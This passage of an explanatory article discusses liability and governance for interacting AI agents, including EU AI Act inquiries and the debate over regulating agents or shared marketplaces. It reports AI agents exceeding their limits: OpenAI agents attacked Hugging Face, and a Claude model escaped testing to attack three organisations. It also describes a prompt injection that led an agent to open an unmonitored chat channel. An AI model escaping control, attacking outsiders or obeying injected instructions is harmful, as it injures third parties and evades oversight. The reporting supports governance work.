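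Official guidance deals more with preventing harm than with dividing the resulting losses. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary and asks organisations to make people meaningfully accountable for what their agents do. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which Australia's signals intelligence agency published with its partners in the Five Eyes alliance, covers cyber security. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on single agents. Following them may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but they are only guidance and don't determine how a court would split a loss between two companies.

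### The European Commission's first cases

The first real test of the AI Act in this area concerns AI developers, not the companies that use their agents. In October 2026, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents from that summer. One was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the other, according to Anthropic, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

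*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could follow that month or slip to January. The European Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Whether the Act applies is disputed, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had doubted in October that the Act extends that far. If the exemption holds, the Act would cover an agent that misbehaves while a customer is using it, but might not cover a more dangerous one that escapes from its developer's laboratory. In either case, the civil courts would have to decide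 who pays the organisations that the agents attacked.

### Govern the agents or the places where they meet?

Reid and colleagues argue that governance should aim at the system of interacting agents, including the files, markets and networks they share, because some failures don't belong to any one agent. They say that making each agent safe, which most work on agent safety has tried to do so far, can't be enough.

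Competition strengthens their argument, because an insurer that restrains its own agent loses repair slots to insurers that don't. A quota enforced by the booking system applies equally to everyone. Research on fisheries and pastures supports this approach. Communities have sustained these shared resources for long periods where they had monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rose with repeated offences.

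But rules for a shared setting work only while agents stay in it. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a malicious instruction could make an OpenClaw agent open a new chat connection, through which the attacker's bot could send it messages. No marketplace could have monitored that conversation, so the only protection would have been the agent's own resistance and its owner's limits on its connections. Many dealings on the open internet happen outside any setting that has an owner. Safer agents also make fewer mistakes for other agents to pass on.

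The owner of a setting may also have the wrong incentives. A marketplace that takes 10% of each sale earns more when sellers' agents keep prices high, at least until customers leave. It would have to police the high prices it profits from, so a regulator may need to check that it does. A developer has a similar conflict when it decides how much to spend on testing, but customers can switch to another developer more easily than they can leave a marketplace where all the sellers are.

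The two approaches compete for money and attention more than they contradict each other, and Reid and colleagues recommend controls of both kinds. A limit on the combined actions of several agents, such as a spending cap or a quota, belongs in the shared system because no agent can reliably enforce it alone. Controls against lying to a counterparty or obeying a stranger's instructions are better built into the agent, since a platform may never detect such behaviour.

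They disagree more sharply about timing. Reid and colleagues warn that shared identity systems, monitoring and emergency brakes are easier to build now than after millions of agents are already working in other ways. But agents from different organisations still seldom interact on purpose, so anyone who designs these systems today has to guess how the agents will behave. A poor standard that everyone adopts could be as hard to fix as the lack of one. Identities with a named principal and logs that can be joined are the safest things to build early, because they will be useful whichever failures turn out to be common.
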